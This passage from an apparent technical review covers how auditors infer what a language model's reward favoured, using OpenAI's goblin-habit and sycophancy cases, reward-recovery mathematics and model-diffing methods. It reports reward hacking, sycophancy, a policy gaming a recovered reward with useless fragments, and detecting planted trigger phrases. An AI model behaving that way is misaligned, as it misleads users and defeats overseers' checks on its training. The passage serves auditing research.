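The scores in each comparison were comparable because the answers were to the same task. But the 76.2 per cent figure is a share of datasets and, like a win rate, does not measure how much a goblin added to the score. The answers were also not counterfactual pairs, so those with a goblin may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Scoring the same answer with and without "goblin" replaced by an ordinary word would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The simpler comparison was enough to decide which of many reward signals to investigate.

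The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 20 to 60 mentions per 10,000 answers with the prompt would be matched by a rise from about 1 to 3 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

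Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for a model to imitate, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples may pick up the habit even if its own reward signal neither rewards nor penalises it. Anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour therefore has to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation.

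OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the personality was withdrawn. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy style. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning goblins. The fall in GPT-5.4's mentions reflects the loss of the Nerdy prompt in daily use, so it does not test whether the reward caused them. A stronger test would train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward.

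No existing check counted mentions of goblins, and probably no one would have thought to propose one in advance. An LLM judge grading answers for helpfulness or playfulness could have approved every answer that mentioned them. People noticed the habit only after seeing the same word repeatedly in unrelated conversations.

### From behaviour to reward

In both the GPT-4o case and the goblin case, the first sign of trouble was a change in behaviour, and OpenAI examined the rewards afterwards. It already had the reward signals, but it could not run the comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward until someone had identified the word to look for. Reports such as "oddly overfamiliar" and "slightly off" were accurate but did not specify a property that an investigator could count. Automated descriptions of the differences between two models are one way to turn such impressions into testable properties.

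The delay was shorter when the behaviour was more conspicuous. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days of the release, whereas about four months passed between the first count of goblin mentions and the discovery that they were connected with the Nerdy personality. The case of calculator hacking suggests that auditing behaviour before release could shorten the delay, provided that the replayed conversations bring out the behaviour often enough.

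We cannot tell from these cases how often reward signals favour something unforeseen. They all come from OpenAI, which chose to publish them, and each involved behaviour that was harmful, deceptive or funny enough to attract attention. A reward for slightly longer introductions might never prompt an investigation. We also cannot conclude that searching the rewards before the behaviour appeared would have failed, since OpenAI does not report having tried it.

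## Calculating a reward from a change in behaviour

A short calculation recovers the reward from a policy's behaviour if the policy has reached the optimum of the penalised training objective and we know the strength of the penalty and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each answer. Real training runs meet these conditions only partly, so researchers have also tried to estimate rewards statistically from samples of a model's answers.

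### The log-ratio formula

The exact solution for the ideal policy, written with its scaling factor $Z(x)$, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

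Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train policies directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. An auditor can use the same formula to work backwards from a trained policy to a reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which takes too much computation to evaluate. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's reward from another's.

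Take a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$. Training moves their probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained policy | Ratio | β × log ratio | Reward above the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.069 | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.139 | 0.208 |

The flattering answer's reward is about 0.208 higher than the plain answer's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means only about 55 people in 100 would prefer the flattering answer, but because the penalty was weak, its odds against the plain answer rose eightfold. The detailed answer is exactly as common as before, but its reward is also higher than the plain answer's. An auditor who looked only for behaviours that had become more frequent would have missed that higher reward.

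The result depends on β. If β were 0.5, the same probabilities would imply a reward difference of 1.04. An outsider who doesn't know β can still calculate the ratios between reward differences. Here, the flattering answer's lead over the plain one is three times the detailed answer's lead over the plain one.

### Prompts, unfinished training and missing answers

A reward model could add 5 points to every answer to a prompt about poetry without changing the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. We therefore can't tell from the policy's behaviour whether the reward model scores answers about poetry above tax advice.

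This also makes it misleading to compare how much a behaviour grew on different prompts. Suppose the three answers earn the same rewards on a second prompt, but the reference model flatters 80 per cent of the time and gives the other two answers 10 per cent each. Training raises flattery to 95.5 per cent. The log-ratio term for flattery is now 0.018 instead of 0.139, so the reward for flattery looks much weaker, but the difference between the flattering and plain answers is still 0.208. Auditors should therefore calculate the differences within each prompt before comparing them across prompts.

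Stopping training early distorts even these differences. In a simplified model, each answer has its own parameter and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Each parameter then changes in proportion to the answer's current probability times its reward advantage over the average, so a rare answer's parameter changes slowly at first. With the rewards in the table, the flattering answer's apparent lead after the first small step is only 1.25 times the detailed answer's lead, when it should be three times. A real network shares its weights among all answers, which makes the distortion harder to predict.

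The choice of training algorithm also affects the calculation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, which can enlarge small differences on one prompt and shrink large ones on another. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would write only the highest-scoring answer, so its probabilities would not show how much lower the others scored.

The formula also attributes every difference between the two models to the reward. Any mentions of goblins that GPT-5.5 learned by imitation would therefore count as rewarded.

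Outsiders usually have to estimate probabilities from samples. With 100 answers from each model, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.208 would run from about 0.13 to 0.29. Changes in rare answers are much harder to measure. If an answer's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, there is a 91 per cent chance that neither set of 100 contains it.

Long answers also rarely repeat word for word, so an auditor has to group them, for example by adding up the probabilities of all the flattering ones. For a group, the formula gives an average weighted heavily towards the highest scores. If half of the reference model's flattering answers score 0 and the other half 0.5, their ordinary average is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.43 when β is 0.1.

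Someone with access to both models' weights can calculate the probability of any text, including answers that never came up in training and that the reward model therefore never scored. Training may still shift the probabilities of these answers, because the network generalises from the answers it wrote during training, but the shift need not match the score the reward model would have given.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the log ratio generalises. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss. One had the usual extra layer that outputs a score, and the other used the log ratio as its score. Across six language models, the log-ratio version was less robust when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers. On mathematics and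 programming questions, it did about as well or better.

They attribute the weakness with paraphrases to the log ratio's heavy dependence on the particular tokens in an answer. Raising the ratio for one answer may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another with the same meaning. An auditor who compares a single flattering answer with a single plain one may therefore be measuring a preference for certain words, and averaging over many wordings reduces this problem.

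In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used the puzzle of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The log ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, although the model could not produce any correct routes itself. Log ratios can therefore contain information about answers that a model practically never writes. However, the model was trained on ready-made correct and incorrect routes. A policy that learns only from its own answers would have had no correct routes to learn from.

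### Traits that always occur together

Even exact probabilities may not show which property of an answer earned the reward. Suppose that every answer that praises the user also ends with an offer of further help, and that no other answer does either. The answers with both traits earn 0.208 more than the rest. If the reward is the sum of a bonus for praise and a bonus for the offer, the policy's behaviour fixes only the total:

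$$w_{\mathrm{praise}} + w_{\mathrm{offer}} = 0.208.$$

Infinitely many pairs of bonuses satisfy this equation. The table gives four, with the factor by which each would multiply an answer's odds relative to an answer with neither trait, again with β at 0.1.

| Bonus for praise | Bonus for offer | Both traits | Praise only | Offer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.208 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.208 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
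| 0.104 | 0.104 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.500 | −0.292 | 8 | 148 | 0.05 |

All four rewards produce the same policy as long as the traits stay together. In the last row, the reward model penalises the offer, but the offer becomes more common because it comes with praise. More data of the same kind would not help. The auditor needs answers that have one trait without the other, and the policy must have had a chance to learn from them. If the auditor has the reward model, it is simpler to write a counterfactual pair and score it.

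The ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to reproduce the policy. But a developer who wants to remove the flattery needs to know which bonus to change. Otherwise, they could delete the offers and leave the praise.

### Partial identifiability

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a reward different kinds of data can determine, given unlimited amounts of each. It groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. No method can use that data alone to distinguish between rewards in the same group, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

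Their results cover tasks with many steps, such as writing an answer if each token counts as a step. One result concerns policies that choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones, much as a penalised policy does. Such a policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change.

In the first kind, reward moves between steps. A reward model might give the 0.208 bonus as soon as the compliment appears or only when the answer ends, and the policy would be the same. Across a whole answer, these movements add up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, which matches the constant in the log-ratio formula.

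The second kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same. In plain text generation, this does not change the reward for any possible answer, because choosing a token always has the same result. It matters for agents that use tools, because the same web search can return different pages.

A policy that always takes the best action, such as one trained to the optimum without a penalty, reveals much less. Its behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. It may also never enter some situations that it could reach, and the reward in those situations can vary greatly without changing the observed behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find a similar pattern in comparisons between two behaviours. Comparisons by a judge who never makes a mistake give only an order, but if the judge makes more mistakes when two behaviours are close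 in value, the error rate shows how far apart they are.

Combining sources can reduce the ambiguity only if they are ambiguous in different ways. Most sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments. In the praise example, that would mean finding prompts on which the reference model sometimes praises without offering help.

They also prove that a reward learned in one environment may be useless in another. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ in the new environment, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can give that action any expected value. The proof requires rewards that depend on both the action and its outcome. An auditor who infers a web-browsing agent's reward from simulated searches therefore has no general guarantee that this reward will predict the agent's behaviour in real searches.

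These theorems assume that the auditor knows how the policy turns rewards into behaviour. This assumption fails for a half-trained policy and for one that acts on its beliefs about what the grader will accept. Skalse and colleagues leave finite data and mistaken assumptions to future work.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

While ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain behaviour already observed. Researchers developed it from the late 1990s onwards and have used it widely in robotics. For example, a program might infer from recordings of a skilled driver how the driver weighs speed against distance from other cars.

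To apply this to language models, researchers treat the trained policy as the expert and an earlier version of the same model as the baseline. Both models answer the same prompts. The researchers then fit a scoring function that ranks the trained policy's answers above the baseline's.

This can work without access to either model's probabilities. In the three-answer example, draw one answer from the trained policy and one from the reference model, and keep the pairs that consist of a flattering answer and a plain one. The flattering answer came from the trained policy in 8 of every 9 such pairs:

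$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.3\times0.1} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

The odds are 8 to 1, and $0.1\times\log 8$ is 0.208, the same difference as before. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of these pairs would therefore recover the reward, up to its scale and the constant for each prompt. It would have all the problems of the log-ratio formula, but it would give the auditor a function that can score new answers.

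In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The training used PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward, which the paper then tried to recover using maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning. This method fits a reward that separates good outputs from bad ones by as wide a margin as possible. The fitted reward was a linear function of the base model's internal states, and the loss penalised scoring a toxic text above a non-toxic one more heavily than other errors.

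The researchers first tried the method on 500 short sentences that described something with a toxic or non-toxic adjective. They used the policy's outputs after training as good examples and the earlier model's toxic outputs as bad ones. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 in classifying the sentences.

In the main experiment, the recovered reward classified toxic and non-toxic comments with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers fitted the reward to 1,500 comments from a labelled toxicity dataset, using them in place of perfect demonstrations. The accuracy may therefore mostly show that a linear function of the model's internal states can separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

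The larger model's behaviour supports this reading. On prompts likely to provoke toxic text, its probability of producing such text fell only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent during the original training, compared with a fall from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent for the smaller model. A change as small as the larger model's could hardly have revealed the reward so clearly.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the models again. The smaller model then produced toxic text 6.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than after training on the original reward. The larger model did so 22.3 per cent of the time. But when the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model was 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. Training on it raised toxicity to 16.5 per cent, above the starting level.

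The experiment also showed partial identifiability in practice. The researchers kept the reward from each of 60 passes over the data. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards classified the comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some gave large bonuses to harmless text, and others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a problem for an auditor, because at most a few of the 60 rewards can resemble the one that trained the policy.

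### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Several of the same researchers then developed a method that keeps track of this uncertainty. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(o)$, which are averages of the language model's internal states over an output $o$. The method begins with a broad bell-shaped distribution centred on zero for every weight, and then updates it with pairs of outputs:

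$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i}\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o_i^{+})-\phi(o_i^{-})]\big).$$

$\theta$ is the list of weights, $o_i^{+}$ and $o_i^{-}$ are the trained policy's and the baseline's outputs for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Values of $\theta$ that give the trained policy's outputs higher scores than the baseline's become more probable. If many values of $\theta$ fit the pairs, the distribution stays wide.

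The researchers tested the method on models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained most of them to avoid toxic continuations of about 20 tokens, again with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. Before training, the smaller models wrote toxic text on 12 to 26 per cent of a set of high-risk prompts, and afterwards most did so on 2 per cent or less. Their behaviour therefore changed much more than that of the 410-million-parameter model in the earlier work. The researchers also ran a test with a reward for helpfulness.

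| Reward and model | Trained policy's output ranked first | Chance of ranking a good text above a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Toxicity, Llama 8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 8B | 72.9% | 70% |

The two models often write such similar text that even the true reward can't be used to identify which model wrote which output, so an accuracy of 75 per cent in the first column doesn't mean that a quarter of the reward is wrong. In the three-answer example, the true reward would rank the trained policy's answer first only about 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The last column is more informative because it tests the recovered reward on single texts. Using the larger model improved the results in that column for toxicity but not for helpfulness, which may be harder to capture with a weighted sum of fixed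 features.

#### What narrows the distribution

Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds and use the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They measure the width of the distribution by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For the 1B Llama model, this figure was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. If the features have 2,048 dimensions, like that model's internal states, the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16 per cent smaller after five rounds than after the single-round fit. The distributions of some weights may have narrowed much more and others hardly at all.

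Bou and colleagues take this narrowing as evidence that the reward has become less ambiguous, and suggest that a widening would be a sign of conflicting data. But the Bradley–Terry likelihood can only add certainty about each weight, so in a fully converged fit, a new round narrows the distribution or leaves it unchanged, even if its pairs contradict all the earlier ones. Dividing the data into rounds adds no information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in five steps as in one.

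The method has a more serious weakness when traits occur together, because it treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose the bonuses for praise and for an offer of help each start with a standard deviation of 1. After many pairs in which the two traits always coincide, an exact calculation would give a precise total but leave the difference between the bonuses as uncertain as before, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The independent approximation cannot represent a known total with an unknown split. If the data are strong enough to reduce each bonus's standard deviation to 0.1, the approximation gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.14, which is ten times too small. The auditor would see two moderate bonuses that both appear well established, when one of them might be zero.

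#### Flagging shortcuts and unfamiliar prompts

A distribution over rewards also gives a range of scores for each text. If the plausible rewards score a text differently, the auditor has reason to distrust its score. Bou and colleagues separate this uncertainty, which more data could reduce, from uncertainty about texts that are borderline under any plausible reward.

To test the warning, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the resulting outputs. They measured how often each method ranked an output from an altered prompt above one from an unaltered prompt, where guessing would score 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average recovered reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the disagreement between plausible rewards scored 0.86 to 0.88. This disagreement also rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of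 0.989.

That correlation is almost automatic. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance of a text's score is a weighted sum of its squared features, and the researchers had standardised the features so that typical texts lie near zero. Unusual texts therefore get a high variance whatever the policy was trained to do. The warning is still useful, since a reward fitted to one kind of text is unreliable on another. It detects a keyword inserted after the fit because the keyword makes the text unusual, but it might miss a shortcut present in all the training pairs, which would look normal.

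#### Training on the recovered reward

The most convincing test was to train the original baseline model on the recovered reward. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did, but the policy learned to hack the reward from round one, avoiding toxic words by writing harmless but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". The single-round fit and the five-round version had shown no such difference in pairwise accuracy, scoring 76.0 and 75.2 per cent. As with reward-model benchmarks, ranking existing answers well did not guarantee that a reward would work when a policy optimised against it.

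Even this test could miss an error, because a recovered reward that mixed up two inseparable traits could train a policy just like the original as long as the traits stayed together during the new training. Bou and colleagues acknowledge further limits, including the linear reward, the dependence on good features, the use of a classifier as the true reward and the modest size of the models.

### A score without a name

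Both experiments recovered a reward that the researchers already knew about. They chose a property (toxicity or helpfulness), prompts that would bring it out, and a classifier or reward model to check the result. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone auditing a closed model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, so the auditor must already have a property in mind.

These methods produce a list of weights on a model's internal features, and a single feature rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. An auditor can use the weights to score two million answers but can't tell from them why one answer scores higher than another. If the recovered reward favoured answers that mention goblins, the auditor would see only that certain answers scored well.

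One way to get interpretable numbers is to define the possible outcomes beforehand. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a language model how likely various unknowns are and what it would decide, then fit the costs that best explain its decisions. They also check whether the model can describe an objective that matches those costs. Each cost has a clear meaning because the researchers set up the decision problem, but the method cannot add an outcome they left out.

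To find an unforeseen objective, somebody still has to read the answers and describe the difference. They can sort thousands of answers by the recovered reward and start with the highest and lowest scores. They can then check an objective named in plain language, such as "praises the user's question", on new answers, which is hard to do with a list of 2,048 weights.

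## Describing how a model changed between two snapshots

A language model can do much of the work of reading and comparing answers. Researchers give it one set of answers from before training and one from after, and ask how the two sets differ, without listing traits to look for. The model can read only a small share of the answers at once and often suggests differences that turn out to be false, so the researchers test each suggestion on other answers.

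### Proposing differences and testing them

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed this method for any two collections of text. The language model GPT-3 was the proposer, but its prompt had room for only five texts from each collection. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and filled most of the prompts with texts that it classified confidently. GPT-3 suggested 60 descriptions, such as "is military-related". A second model, the verifier, checked each description on 400 random pairs, each made up of one text from each collection. It judged every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the text that came first.

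The test used 54 datasets for which people had already written descriptions. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its own came close to the human description in 4 of them. It did so in 17 when the verifier ranked its suggestions, and in 33 after extra training as a proposer. A larger model with the same training reached 41, or 76 per cent. The system's output also showed that a dataset for studying subjective language contrasted film reviews with plot summaries, which many researchers who used it had not realised.

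A proposer that makes enough suggestions will produce some that pass a test by luck. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, split each collection in half to guard against this. Their system generated findings from one half, and human annotators checked a selection of them on the other. Of the 21 findings they checked, 13 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for testing many hypotheses, that kept the expected share of false findings below 10 per cent.

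To illustrate the correction, suppose a developer compares an assistant before and after reward training. The proposer reads 20 pairs of answers and suggests 20 properties. An LLM judge then looks for each property in 400 new answers from each model to different random prompts. The table lists the five properties with the smallest p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if training had not changed the property.

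| Property of the answer | Before | After | p-value | Limit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's question | 24 (6%) | 72 (18%) | under 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| Offers further help | 120 (30%) | 168 (42%) | under 0.001 | 0.010 | yes |
| Recommends a brand by name | 4 (1%) | 15 (3.75%) | 0.011 | 0.015 | yes |
| Uses a numbered list | 100 (25%) | 128 (32%) | 0.028 | 0.020 | no |
| Expresses doubt | 88 (22%) | 68 (17%) | 0.074 | 0.025 | no |

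Numbered lists would pass at the usual 5 per cent level, but the correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $k$-th a limit of $0.10 \times k/20$. The developer finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then keeps that property and all those with smaller p-values. The other 15 properties have p-values above 0.10, the largest limit, so none of them pass and the developer keeps three properties in total.

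No fixed list of changes would include the brand recommendations, and the proposer could easily have missed them. The trained model recommended a brand in 3.75 per cent of its answers, so there was a 47 per cent chance that none of the 20 answers the proposer read would contain a recommendation. The statistical test would not have caught the omission, because it can only reject false suggestions.

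The estimated size of a difference also depends on who judges it. For five findings that Zhong and colleagues describe in detail, a language model estimated differences 1.4 to 3 times as large as human annotators did. Some of this gap may come from the choice of texts, because the language model judged the same half of the data that had suggested the findings.

### Comparing two language models

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to pairs of language models answering the same prompts. GPT-4o reads the answers in batches of five prompts and proposes axes along which they differ, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. Two other models judge which answer is further along each axis. Each judges every pair in both orders and records a tie if its verdict depends on the order. VibeCheck discards an axis if the two judges agree little more than they would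 by chance, or if the axis barely separates the models.

A simple classifier then uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer. The proposer reads the pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for axes not yet on the list. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds and found that new axes no longer reduced the errors much after three to five rounds.

VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using real conversations in which users had chosen between Llama and one of the other two. The axes it found identified the model with 80 per cent accuracy and predicted the user's choice with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama was friendlier, funnier and more willing to say something controversial. An auditor could replace the users' choices with a reward model's scores and see which axes predict a high score, although this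 would show only a correlation.

In a separate test, the researchers compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that ChatGPT made up facts and that ChatGPT kept to the literal question while humans picked up hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, a GPT model, because GPT models have the same weaknesses. The same problem could affect an audit for reward hacking. If the LLM judge that supplies the reward accepts a false but confident answer, a similar model used as the proposer may also miss the error.

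A more recent version of the method looks for differences on each prompt separately. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model lists the differences for each of 1,000 real user prompts, a program groups similar ones, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. An LLM judge then checks the sentences on 500 further prompts. The researchers report both how often a difference appears and how often it points to the right model, because a single average can't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a common but weak one.

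They compared this pipeline with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. The second pipeline runs both sets of answers through a third model that has such an autoencoder, and reports the features whose frequency differs most. The two pipelines were about equally accurate, but they described differences at different levels of abstraction. When a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, the language-model pipeline reported the tables and the autoencoder pipeline reported pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed this change, which Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's.

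In another experiment, the researchers compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both pipelines detected the harmful advice, although the models differed in this respect on only 3.4 per cent of the test prompts. Only the language model's list included the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

### Amplifying a rare change

These pipelines have little chance of finding much rarer behaviours, such as one that occurs once in 10,000 answers. One way round this is to exaggerate the difference between the two models until the behaviour becomes common.

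Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research update from a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, does this with logits. These are the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. At every step of writing an answer, the method computes the logits $\ell$ of the models before and after training and samples the next token from

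$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the trained model's probability for each token by $(p_{\mathrm{after}}/p_{\mathrm{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 10, so the amplified probability is about 1 in 1,000 with $\alpha = 1$ and about 1 in 100 with $\alpha = 2$. A rare token whose probability did not change stays about as rare.

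If the trained model has reached the optimum for a penalty of strength $\beta$, the formula for the ideal policy implies that amplifying a single choice gives the policy that the same reward would have produced with a weaker penalty of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. In the earlier example with three answers, training raised flattery from 10 to 40 per cent. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 78 per cent, as halving the penalty would. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because the method rescales the probabilities after every token.

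Goodfire tested the method in three experiments on small models:

| Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A planted hostile phrase, on prompts without the word that triggers it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

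In the medical case, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. The reinforcement learning case suggests that the method can also give early warning. The model refused the request all 50,000 times before training and still did so after 5 per cent of the run, but by the end it complied in 1 of 100 attempts.

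These figures overstate how easy discovery would be, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to count. In the medical experiment they used prompts that earlier work had found especially good at provoking harmful answers, and in the reinforcement learning experiment they used a single request. An auditor without that knowledge would still need a person or a proposer to read the amplified answers and notice what is odd. Goodfire also warns that amplified rates do not measure how common a behaviour is in ordinary use. A large $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the two models differ. Unlike VibeCheck, the method needs access to both models' logits.

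Amplification strengthens every ordinary difference along with the unusual one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) argues that existing comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors are looking for. It proposes another way to amplify differences in logits, and a method that reduces the change in the model's weights to its dominant direction.

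### Reading changes inside the model

Training also changes a model's internal states, which may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to measure what a model had learned from its reward and compare this with the actual reward. They used PPO to train three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward added up ratings from a sentiment dictionary, in which people had scored words from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew the true feedback for each word.

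The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most. They gave each model sets of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and used the distance between its internal states for "great" and "okay" to measure how strongly it had learned to favour "great". They then trained a regression, known as a probe, to predict these distances from the autoencoder's features, and compared the probe's ratings with the dictionary.

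The probes' ratings correlated with the dictionary's to a statistically significant degree for only one of the three models, Pythia-160M. Even there, the rank correlation was only 0.093, so the probe put roughly 55 of every 100 pairs of words in the right order. For another model, the probe rated "precious" at −0.81, although the dictionary gives it 2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, and classified 76 to 82 per cent of positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of negative words correctly. The probe for Pythia-160M was more accurate for words that the trained model wrote often, as one would expect if a policy learns only from its own answers.

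It is hard to tell how much of this came from the reward. During fitting, the researchers labelled the example words as positive or negative, and a language model can usually distinguish "great" from "awful" before any reward training. Their baseline was a regression with random weights, but a probe fitted to the original model would have been a better comparison. Some of the features did matter to the trained models. When the researchers switched off the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160M and from 2.07 to 1.96 for a smaller model, but did not change for the third. Those features may also have existed before the reward training.

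Direct comparisons of two models' features can also mislead because a feature that appears new after training may have a close counterpart in the original model. Research on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for work on the internals of language models, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found that the features exclusive to one were often similar to those exclusive to the other and responded to similar text.

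#### Predicting the change from the training data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the comparisons that will train the model and predict how it will change. They used Dolci, an open dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, and trained on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that needs no separate reward model. Before this training, they ran a sparse autoencoder over both answers in each pair and grouped features that tend to occur together. They also grouped pairs whose answers had similar features. For a group of pairs $B$ and a group of features, they computed

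$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_i],$$

where $u_i$ is positive if the features are more common in the chosen answer of pair $i$ and negative if they are more common in the rejected one. Suppose features connected with flattery average +0.20 in pairs about physics and +0.02 elsewhere. Then $\Delta$ is 0.18, which suggests that training will encourage flattery in answers about physics in particular. The subtraction removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen answers. The researchers kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

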